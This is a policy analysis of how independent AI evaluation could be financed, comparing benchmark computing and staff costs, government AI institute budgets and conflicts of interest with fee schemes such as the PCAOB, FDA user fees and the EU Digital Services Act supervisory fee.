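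Human baselines can cost far more than an agent's attempt. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, includes 71 attempts by human experts. At up to eight hours each, the attempts could have taken 568 hours and cost $56,800, assuming $100 an hour. The processors for one pass by an agent cost $140 to $840. But the experts only have to do the tasks once, so after 68 agent passes at $840 each, METR would have spent more on computing than on the experts.

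An audit may need almost no computing if the examiners spend their time reading records and questioning staff. The claim that labor is the main cost is probably most accurate for audits, though it is hard to check because the contracts are confidential.

### The price of running a test

The price of a test has two parts. Model usage is the fee a developer charges when somebody sends its model a request, and it depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Computing is the rent for any other processors that the test needs. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives the first figure below and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the rest:

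| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of testing one agent once |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceBench | Makes AI models run faster, in 12 two-hour runs | $70 to $1,650 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Attempts seven AI research tasks | $140 to $840, processors only |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions, with a day for each | About $5,500 |
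| PaperBench | Reproduces the results of 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

In InferenceBench, the processors cost about $48 whichever agent is tested, so model usage makes up around 97% of the cost of the most expensive evaluation. In MLE-bench, the agent trains its own models, and processors account for about half of the cost. The difference matters to a fund because a developer can waive the fee for using its own model, but somebody still has to rent the processors.

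Many tests cost little compared with staff. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800 in usage fees. That is less than the cost of one working day for an employee who costs $300,000 a year.

A fund would have trouble setting a standard price, because the same test can cost very different amounts with different models. *Video2World* (2026) tested nine methods on 222 tasks and spent about $9,700 on model usage. Two of the models cost around $14 per task and accounted for 63% of the bill, while GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 per task. Examiners might avoid the expensive models if a fund paid a fixed sum per test, but they would have little reason to economise if it covered the full cost.

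AI models now also do some of the work that used to need people, which makes it a computing cost. For example, an AI model applies PaperBench's 8,316 grading criteria for about $1,320 per evaluation. OpenAI made a cheaper version because many research groups could not afford the full one.

### When computing costs more than people

An agent may succeed once by luck, so careful evaluators repeat the test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a case in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently across eight runs. Running all of HAL's tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

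Suppose four employees spend six weeks evaluating a new model. At $300,000 a year each, their time costs about $138,500. HAL's nine benchmarks cost an average of $4,400 per model, and PaperBench costs $9,500. The balance then depends on how much the team runs:

| Tests | Staff | Model usage and computing | Share of total that is not staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL's benchmarks, once | $138,500 | $4,400 | 3% |
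| HAL's benchmarks, eight times | $138,500 | $35,600 | 20% |
| Both HAL's benchmarks and PaperBench, eight times | $138,500 | $111,600 | 45% |
| All of that for three versions of the model | $138,500 | $334,700 | 71% |

Staff would probably need more time to check the results of the larger programmes, so 71% is somewhat high. The costs of secure access and reporting would lower it further. But the main cost can clearly change from people to computing even if the kind of test stays the same. A fund that paid only for computing would cover almost none of the cost of the first programme but most of the cost of the last.

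Computing can make up an even larger share of the cost of monitoring, because monitoring continues for as long as people use the system. The most expensive model listed in *EarlyEval* (2026) cost more than $2,200 to run once through a set of software problems that include images. At $2,200 a run, weekly testing would cost $114,400 a year and daily testing $803,000, which is more than the cost of two employees. A company could use a smaller sample of problems, but it might also have a second AI model read everything its agents do, and that cost would grow with every new customer.

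Researchers could cut the computing for older benchmarks, which consist of separate questions, by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the equivalent reduction is a factor of two to three and a half. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests and publish only a final score, so sharing results would also save money. A fund could require its recipients to share the detailed records, but it would need exceptions, because a developer that knew how an examiner tests could prepare its model for the questions.

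Spending too little on evaluation is itself a risk, because an agent that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one, which a criminal or hostile state could pay for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's concern that cheap tests lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack.

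### What governments pay

The AI Security Institute had £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years to maintain its existing work. In October 2026, the government promised an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say how long this money has to last, but if it covered the same four years, the institute would have £90 million a year.

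DSIT's plan gives only a total for the AI Security Institute, so it does not show whether staff or computing costs more. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. At an assumed £150,000 each, 100 of them would cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the 2025–26 budget. Some of the rest pays for policy, operations and strategy teams rather than computing. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Unless it pays the full cost of using them, its budget understates the public cost of its computing.

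The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less funding. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it for the 2026 financial year, Federal Budget IQ reports. The money was part of at least $55 million for AI research at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asks the budget-writing committees to give priority to this work in 2027. A NIST budget presentation puts the centre's current funding at $11 million and proposes raising it to $28 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million was nearly eight times the centre's $11 million.

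Public funding means developers don't pay their own examiners, but it can expose the examiners to political pressure. The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In Britain, Computer Weekly reported that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That could give the institute's warnings more influence, or make it harder for the institute to publish warnings that embarrass the government.

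Other governments share some of the work. Brundage and colleagues describe a joint exercise to test AI agents, announced in July 2025, that involved the European Commission and eight countries. Joint exercises can spread the cost of designing tests, though each government still needs people who understand the results.

### What developers and philanthropists pay

Independent assessors get much of their money from philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie call unpredictable and too small to support the number of assessors that governments and the public want. Donors can change priorities, and a small non-profit may struggle to hire an expensive specialist on a grant that could end next year.

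Philanthropists and industry pay into the AI Safety Fund, which is linked to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first, so the companies did not handle the grants themselves. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the common fund they propose could start as an expansion of this one.

Developers also contribute access and their employees' time. The UK announcement in October included up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory will use the credits to work on biological threats, not to test the companies' models, but developers could support examiners in the same way. Credits would cover model usage but not salaries, and would make it awkward for an examiner to criticise the company that supplied them.

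A developer can raise an assessor's costs by restricting access to its model or updating it during testing. Assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and sometimes get only days. Brundage and colleagues list other obstacles, including strict limits on how many requests an assessor may send, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. If an update forced the team of four to repeat two weeks of work, their time alone would cost another $46,000. The developer would pay none of this unless the contract required it to.

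### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. The evaluators would have employee-like privileges and could examine models before release, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation business.

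Embedding evaluators at the developer could make secure access cheaper. An evaluator who works on the developer's own systems does not need a protected copy of the model elsewhere and can talk to the engineers who built it. The developer would bear much of the cost, which seems fair because it controls the systems and benefits from keeping them secure. But the developer also decides how much the evaluator sees and how long the work can take, and limits on both have already raised doubts about the strength of the findings.

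Publication has also caused tension. A developer has good reasons to keep some findings private, since a full report might reveal trade secrets or explain how to carry out a cyberattack. But a developer that can withhold findings for these reasons could also hide an embarrassing result. As a partial solution, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This is better than taking the developer's word, but readers still have to trust METR about what is missing.

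Kalkar and colleagues would let companies protect confidential information but not suppress important findings. Each evaluation would produce a public statement of its result and limits, along with fuller versions for the company and its overseers. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that there was not enough to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding it. Writing and checking several versions of a report takes staff time, which a fund that paid only for tests would not cover.

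The promises are also voluntary. Unless a law or contract prevented it, one of the companies could stop inviting evaluators after a finding that damaged it.

### What the new laws require, and who gets the bill

Four American states passed laws on AI audits or verification in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues summarise what each requires. The last column is an inference from who has to act:

| Law | Requirement | Likely payer |
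|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | The state approves verification organisations, but no company has to use one | The organisation for its approval, and any company that chooses to hire it |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | The auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot lets the state select up to five verification organisations | The state for running the pilot, and companies that volunteer |
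| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies whether verification would be useful | The state |

Only the Illinois law requires audits. Those audits cover developers' assessments of catastrophic risks, so they leave out many ordinary problems, such as an AI tutor that teaches fractions badly. The number of auditors needed may be manageable. If ten developers each needed ten auditors for three months, the work would take 25 person-years and cost $7.5 million at $300,000 per person-year. Brundage and colleagues think existing talent could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels of scrutiny, but not at the highest.

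California's approach could leave verification organisations short of customers. They have to show expertise, independence and sound methods to win approval, but approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will hire them. Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer, because those that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A company sued by a customer, for example, could cite the verification as evidence in its favour. This encourages companies to pay for verification, but also to want it to be lenient.

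California, New York and Illinois have concentrated on disclosure, with laws about transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls required transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules. Disclosure is cheaper than an audit, since the developer only has to write down what it does. But Brundage and colleagues argue that important details are often legitimately confidential, so the public would still need somebody to inspect them.

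In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI can follow a code of practice to gain a presumption that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires independent outside evaluations, but only to the extent that a developer can find qualified assessors. The developer pays for these evaluations, but no one in particular is responsible for the supply of assessors. If no one pays to train assessors, the shortage could excuse developers from hiring them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta had not signed it as of January 2026.

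### When the company under examination pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities that paid investors out of the borrowers' repayments. Investors relied on credit rating agencies to judge the risk, but the bank selling the security chose and paid the agency. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could try another. Kalkar and colleagues write that securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings this way, then lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

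Shopping for a rating can produce bad ones even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a risky security the top rating. A bank that has to accept the first answer gets the wrong rating 20% of the time. If it can ask all three and use the best answer, the chance is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%

This assumes the agencies make independent mistakes. If all three use the same faulty method, the bank gains less by asking a second agency, but nobody is likely to catch the error.

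An agency paid by investors could also have been mistaken about house prices, so payment does not explain everything that went wrong. The crisis is strong evidence that paying for your own rating is dangerous, but it does not show how much better another arrangement would have worked. Brundage and colleagues say the evidence on alternatives is limited and recommend more research instead of a particular payment model.

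AI assessors have some of the same incentives as the rating agencies. Suppose an assessor with 15 staff has costs of $4.5 million a year, and one developer pays it $1 million. Losing that contract would remove more than a fifth of the money it needs. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. They also cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron and then overlooked signs of fraud there. To avoid the same conflict of interest, an AI assessor should not also sell advice to the companies it assesses.

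An assessor can feel this pressure even if a philanthropist pays its whole budget. The assessor still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and it may lose that permission if it writes a harsh report. The pool of experts is also small, so assessors and developers' employees often know each other and think about risk in similar ways. A fund that paid assessors would weaken the financial pressure, but only a legal right of access would remove the need to stay on good terms with the developer.

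Compulsory audits could give companies more reason to shop for the cheapest or friendliest acceptable auditor. A company that volunteers for an assessment can usually decline the next one if it dislikes the result, but a company that must be audited every year has to hire somebody. Illinois requires its auditors to be "financially independent" of the frontier developers. If developers pay the audit fee, this rule has to allow at least that payment, and someone will have to decide whether it also allows consulting work or an auditor that gets half its income from one client.

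## Fees that pay for inspection in other industries

Listed companies and drug makers in the United States, and the largest online platforms in the European Union, must pay fees that help fund oversight of their own industries. Much of the money pays for staff and information systems, including the kind of salaries that schools must cover themselves under E-Rate. Companies cannot choose the inspectors their fees support, but listed companies and online platforms must also hire a separate auditor, which they choose themselves.

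### Overseeing the auditors of listed companies

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets standards for their work. Because Congress created the board itself, the board doesn't have USAC's legal problem.

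Each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The fee pays for the board that checks the auditor's work.

Section 109 of the Act makes listed companies and securities brokers and dealers pay an annual "accounting support fee". The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the total cannot exceed the expenses the board is allowed to recover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, must approve both the budget and the fee. Listed companies divide their part by market value:

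company's fee = total charged to listed companies × company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies

The total for 2026 was $280.3 million. If the paying companies were worth $60 trillion together, a company worth $1 billion would owe about $4,700 and one worth $100 billion would owe about $467,000. Large companies often pay their auditors more than $10 million a year, so the fee adds little to what they spend on audits. But market value is a crude measure of how much oversight an audit needs, since a company with simple accounts pays as much as an equally valuable one with hundreds of foreign subsidiaries.

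The board's budget is shrinking. The 2026 figures come from Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, and the 2027 budget from Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | $350 million, awaiting SEC approval |
| Total fee | About $375 million | $306 million | Not yet reported |

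The 2026 fee is $56.1 million less than the budget. Of that gap, $2.2 million comes from automatic federal spending cuts, which apply to the board even though companies fund it. The board had to hold back $22.8 million in 2025 but only $20.6 million in 2026, and the SEC took the difference off the fee. Money left from earlier years presumably covers most of the rest.

Staff are the board's main expense. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* puts personnel costs at $272.9 million, about 75% of the budget, and reports that the board expected to shrink from 864 employees to 817 during the year. That is about $325,000 per employee, a little more than the $300,000 assumed earlier for AI evaluators. The budget also covers the board's software and analytical tools, which the board promises to improve in its new five-year plan.

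### Who can put pressure on the audit board

A listed company cannot withhold its fee because the board criticised its auditor, and the board decides which audits to inspect. The board is therefore far more independent of the companies that pay it than an AI assessor is of a developer whose next contract it needs.

The SEC has much more influence. Its review of the 2026 budget began in March 2025 and ended in January 2026, and the board may spend only what the approved budget allows. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins called this oversight "a crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms and said the fee works like a tax on public companies. He has a point, because companies cannot refuse to pay and someone should check whether the board spends their money well.

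But whoever controls the budget can also weaken the inspector. The SEC cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reported. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board planned to close the office that represents investors. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the final law left this out.

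A compulsory fee therefore protects an inspector's income only as far as the body that approves the budget wants it to. Some of the cuts may have removed waste, and none of this shows that audits have become worse.

There is some evidence that the inspections help. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that kept the board's inspectors out. He found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that an outside inspector can improve an audit even when the client pays the auditor.

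The fee did not prevent a conflict of interest over jobs. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from people who had left the board for KPMG, and some came from a board employee who wanted a job there. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI evaluation fund would need rules about staff moving between the fund and AI companies, as well as rules about fees.

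### Fees for reviewing new medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees to review new medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Before then it relied on general revenue and had too few reviewers, so companies could wait years for a decision. They accepted the fees in return for faster reviews.

Congress renews the fees every five years, and the present authority runs until September 2027. A company pays an application fee when it submits a medicine for approval and an annual programme fee for each approved product, up to five products per application. The law sets a revenue target through a formula that takes account of inflation and workload, and divides it between the two fees:

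application fee = 20% of target revenue ÷ expected number of full applications

programme fee = 80% of target revenue ÷ expected number of products that owe the fee

For the 2024 fiscal year the target was $1.422 billion. The FDA expected the equivalent of 70.25 full applications and 2,730 programme fees, so it set the application fee at $4.05 million and the programme fee at $416,734. By the 2026 fiscal year the fees had risen to $4.68 million and $442,213. An application that needs no clinical data costs half as much, and a small company can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application.

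The law lets the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing medicines, but it defines the costs of review broadly. They include employees, contractors, expert committees, computer systems, buildings and scientific equipment.

For the first decade, however, the fees could not pay for monitoring medicines after approval. Congress let them pay for some of this monitoring in 2002 and much more in 2007. An AI fund that paid only for tests before release would likewise not pay to find faults that appear only when many people use a system.

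Several rules separate the fee from the FDA's decision. The company owes the application fee whatever the outcome, and it cannot choose its reviewer. The FDA must also keep spending a minimum amount of general revenue on reviews, so Congress can't simply replace tax money with fees.

The FDA would gain little money from approving a medicine too leniently. Each approved product owes the programme fee, but the formula sets total revenue, so an additional product mostly lowers the fee on all the others.

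Companies have a better opportunity to influence the FDA when the fees are up for renewal. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry, then sends the agreement to Congress. Under the current goals, it aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new kinds of medicine within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers, so it has a strong reason to reach an agreement.

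### Did the fees change the FDA's decisions?

The fees almost certainly sped up reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new medicines had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

Speed could come at the expense of safety. The GAO also compared new medicines approved before and after the fees began:

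| Approved | New medicines | Later withdrawn for safety reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1992 | 193 | 6 | 3.1% |
| 1993–2000 | 259 | 9 | 3.5% |

The difference is too small to say much. One fewer withdrawal in the second period would have made the two shares equal.

In a 2008 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that medicines the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with medicines it approved at other times. These medicines also had 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind. FDA officials disputed the data, and the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because companies withdraw few medicines. Still, it is plausible that reviewers short of time sometimes approve medicines they would otherwise have examined further.

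The deadline would cause that, rather than the payment. A tax-funded FDA with the same ten-month goal would face the same pressure. But drug companies wanted deadlines in return for their money, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

Faster approval also saves lives when a medicine works. The economist Tomas Philipson and co-authors estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the fee system had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years to medicines that were later withdrawn. These figures depend on assumptions about the value of each medicine, but they are a reasonable argument for the fees.

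The argument for quick review is weaker for AI than for medicine. A patient can die waiting for a drug, while delaying a slightly better chatbot usually does less harm. Lawmakers could fund AI examiners through a fee without promising the companies a quick answer.

The GAO found that the FDA moved staff and money away from other work to keep its own spending on reviews above the legal minimum. A fee can therefore distort an agency's priorities even if it never changes a decision, and counting withdrawals would not detect this.

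### The EU fee on very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services and charges their owners for the supervision. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that there were 28 such services after the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026.

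Under Article 43, the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs and divides them among companies, mainly by number of users. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) describes the method. No company pays more than 0.05% of its annual worldwide net income, which normally means the profit of the whole group. If the limit reduces one company's bill, the others pay the difference.

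Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three companies each run one service for the full year. The figures are invented:

| Company | Users | Share by users | Annual profit | Most it can owe | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | €25 million | €80 billion | €40 million | €30 million |
| B | 60 million | €15 million | €50 billion | €25 million | €18 million |
| C | 40 million | €10 million | €4 billion | €2 million | €2 million |

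Companies A and B split the €8 million that company C does not pay, in proportion to their original shares. The Commission recovers its whole cost, but the fee is partly a charge on profits. A loss-making company would owe nothing however many people used its service, so if OpenAI made a loss, other companies would pay for the supervision of ChatGPT.

The cap protects companies that cannot afford the fee, but it is poorly suited to an industry where a developer can spend heavily, lose money and still run a system that needs close supervision.

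### What the platform fee buys

Few public accounts show so clearly what supervising technology companies costs. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives these costs for the work that the fee covered in 2025:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commission staff, equivalent to about 138 full-time employees | €21.15 million |
| Technical support and building expertise | €9.63 million |
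| IT services from other Commission departments | €4.58 million |
| Outside experts, mostly in IT | €3.55 million |
| Databases, digital tools and IT systems | €2.84 million |
| Meetings, travel and recruitment | €0.78 million |
| Total | €42.56 million |

The rows add up to slightly less than the total because the Commission truncates its figures instead of rounding them. Its own staff account for half of the spending, but people also do much of the work in the other rows. The €3.55 million for outside experts, for instance, includes programmers who build and maintain the databases. A fund that paid for "IT" but not for labour would have trouble deciding whether to cover these programmers.

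Training is an eligible cost, unlike most teacher training under E-Rate. The Commission spent only about €40,000 on training its officers, or roughly €290 per full-time equivalent.

General revenue paid another €3.57 million for tasks including guidance on protecting children and work on smaller online services. The companies with the largest platforms therefore paid about 92% of what the Commission spent on enforcing the Act. They did not have to pay for tasks that the law treats as separate from supervising them.

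The Commission had expected the covered work to cost €58.2 million, which left a surplus of €15.7 million. It attributed part of the surplus to late hiring. The surplus will reduce the estimate for 2027, which should lower companies' later fees. India's telecoms fund, by contrast, has built up a large unspent balance. For 2026 the Commission charged €54.8 million, and every company paid on time.

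*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) argues that EU digital enforcement has too few resources and is vulnerable to political interference. The surplus suggests that money was not the only constraint, at least at the Commission.

The fee makes the Commission depend on the companies it supervises, but paying a large share gives a company little leverage. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, nearly a fifth of the €58.2 million estimate. Meta can challenge its bill in court, but it cannot switch supervisors the way a private assessor's client can switch assessors.

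The Commission has acted against at least one company that pays it fees. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, more than twice the total fees for that year. One fine does not prove that the Commission treats every company firmly, and foreign governments can still put pressure on it.

### The 2025 court rulings

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023. To compare the platforms, the Commission had estimated how many users each one had, using data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures.

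On 10 September 2025, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled in *TikTok Technology v Commission* that the Commission could use one method to count users on all the platforms, because the platforms counted them differently and some of their data was unavailable. But the court found that the Commission was wrong to put the method in an annex to each company's fee decision. The Digital Services Act required a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission can adopt only after consulting national experts and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

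The Commission said a detailed method might need updating every year. The judges were not persuaded that this excused it from the required procedure.

The court annulled both companies' fee decisions, but it temporarily kept them in effect. It had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The decisions can stay in effect for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025).

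That period has not started because appeals continue. The Commission appealed against the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. It has also appealed against the TikTok ruling. By the end of March 2026 there were 11 cases over fees from 2023, 2024 and 2025. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that companies also object to the use of group-wide profits, so the cases could affect the cap as well as how the Commission counts users.

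This dispute resembles the American one over USAC. Each court found that an agency had carried out part of the process without proper authority, but neither said the companies should pay nothing. An AI levy would need a clear legal procedure for measuring its base, because even a sensible method can fail if the agency adopts it in the wrong document.

### Platforms must also pay their own auditors

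The Digital Services Act also requires audits that the fee does not cover. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, makes very large platforms and search engines undergo an independent audit at least once a year "at their own expense". They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the second round of audits, for 2024/2025, covered 23 services.

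The platform chooses its auditor, subject to some limits:

- The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must not do so in the year after it.
- The same auditor cannot do this work for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee cannot depend on the result.

The ban on result-based fees prevents an obvious bribe, but a platform can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Ten years is also long enough for an auditor to become dependent on a client. Detailed EU rules published on EUR-Lex say the platform should write the independence conditions into its contract with the auditor, which makes the audited company responsible for part of the check on its own auditor.

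While the law was still a proposal, the Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) recommended paying auditors from an industry-wide fund. It also recommended that platforms change auditors every few years and that auditors keep audits separate from consulting. The final law includes versions of the last two ideas, but not the fund.

The Commission offers some protection against a lenient auditor because it can investigate the same platform itself. American listed companies have a similar arrangement, in which a public inspector checks the work of their private auditors. This gives the auditors a reason to be careful, but the inspector can look closely at only some of their work.

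### How these fees differ from a universal service fund

Inspection fees are easier to justify than universal service contributions because they fall on companies whose own activities create the risk, even if those companies pass the cost on to customers. A listed company can mislead investors, a medicine can injure patients, and a platform can spread illegal material. Telecoms carriers, by contrast, did not make remote villages expensive to connect. They pay into a universal service fund mainly because they earn money from the network and can help pay for it.

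Another difference is that an E-Rate discount helps the school that receives it, while inspection mainly protects the public. Giving an AI company a discount on inspection would do little good if the company wanted to avoid inspection altogether.

Finally, the schemes divide costs according to whose work it is:

| Fee | What it mainly buys | What the company still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Audit oversight | Inspectors and other PCAOB staff | Its own auditor |
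| Drug review | Reviewers, experts and information systems | Laboratory work and clinical trials |
| Platform supervision | Commission staff, IT and technical support | Its annual audit and the staff who answer questions |

The fee covers the inspector's salary and software, but not the cost of producing the evidence, which can be much larger than the fee. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the main clinical trials behind new medicines had a median cost of $19 million each, about four times the 2026 application fee. Because the company also controls how it runs those trials, the FDA can demand more data and inspect the research sites.

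## Proposals for a pooled fund for AI evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that would make AI companies pay into a fund, which would choose and pay their evaluators. The main bill in the House of Representatives would instead let each developer hire its own evaluator. It would also create a fee, but only to pay for a register of developers.

### How the compulsory fund would work

The case for charging AI companies rests partly on an argument that the economist Steven Shavell made in 1983. A company that does something risky usually knows more about the risk than outsiders do, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the companies should pay for verification, rather than taxpayers or end users. The developers of the most advanced models would pay first, and companies that build products on those models would start paying as the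 system expanded to cover them.

The fee would depend on how much work a company was likely to create. Kalkar and colleagues suggest setting it in bands, based on the company's families of models, how much those models change, how much access the evaluators need and how complex the assessment is. A sliding scale would adjust the fee for company size. Companies would pay in advance, and the law would have to set rules for unused money and for companies that become insolvent.

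The administrator that collected the fees and assigned the work would be part of the body that licenses evaluators, but would have its own governance. Neither evaluators nor AI companies could take part in running it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

To be assigned the AI tutor from the earlier examples, evaluators with experience in both AI and education might submit testing plans with prices. A committee would reject any technically inadequate plan, then compare the cost of the rest. The tutor's maker could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not ask for a different one just to get a more favorable report.

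The fund would pay the evaluator in stages, as the evaluator collected data, delivered evidence and submitted its report. The fee could not depend on how many faults the evaluator found. The administrator would not need to see the findings, which would make it harder to reward favourable ones.

### Charging for work or for spending

Koivula and Tlaie would base the charge on size instead. They calculate that their 0.05% of capital spending would come to between $10 million and $50 million for each leading company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The two methods could divide the same bill very differently. Suppose a fund needs $50 million to carry out 25 evaluations at $2 million each. The figures are invented, apart from the 0.05% rate:

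| Developer | Capital spending on AI | Evaluations needed | Fee by workload | Fee at 0.05% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70 billion | 7 | $14 million | $35 million |
| B | $25 billion | 13 | $26 million | $12.5 million |
| C | $5 billion | 5 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $100 billion | 25 | $50 million | $50 million |

Developer C would pay four times as much under the workload fee. A sliding scale could reduce its bill, but A and B would have to pay the difference.

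The workload fee usefully grows when there is more to test, but it also gives a developer a reason to describe a large change to its model as a small one, so the fund would need its own way of judging changes. A charge on spending avoids this problem, but over time it could raise more or less than evaluation costs.

### What the five accounts would pay for

The administrator would divide the money between five accounts:

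| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations of particular AI systems |
| Protected reserve | Repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting after a fix |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for reusable methods, training, tests of evaluators' skill and better access to information |
| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing findings from many evaluations |
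| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals, financial audits and performance reviews |

The third account is the clearest source of money for tooling and training. For example, a university could get a time-limited grant to build a test environment, which it would have to offer to everyone on equal terms. People who do not license evaluators would review the applications, so that winning a grant could not improve an evaluator's chances of getting a licence.

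The first two accounts would also pay for some tooling, because an evaluator's price would presumably cover software and computing as well as staff. This avoids E-Rate's problem with the school's technician, since the fund would pay for skilled people whether they worked for the evaluator or a subcontractor. The AI company would still have to pay the engineers who answered the evaluator's questions.

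If a company disputed a finding, the administrator could also use the reserve to pay a second evaluator to look again. Neither the company nor the first evaluator could veto this review.

Kalkar and colleagues do not say how much each account should get. Training could easily be underfunded, because a company waiting to release a model would complain about a late evaluation, while a shortage of evaluators five years later would be harder to blame on anyone. Guaranteeing the training account a minimum share would help prevent this.

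### Other ways to replace the company as paymaster

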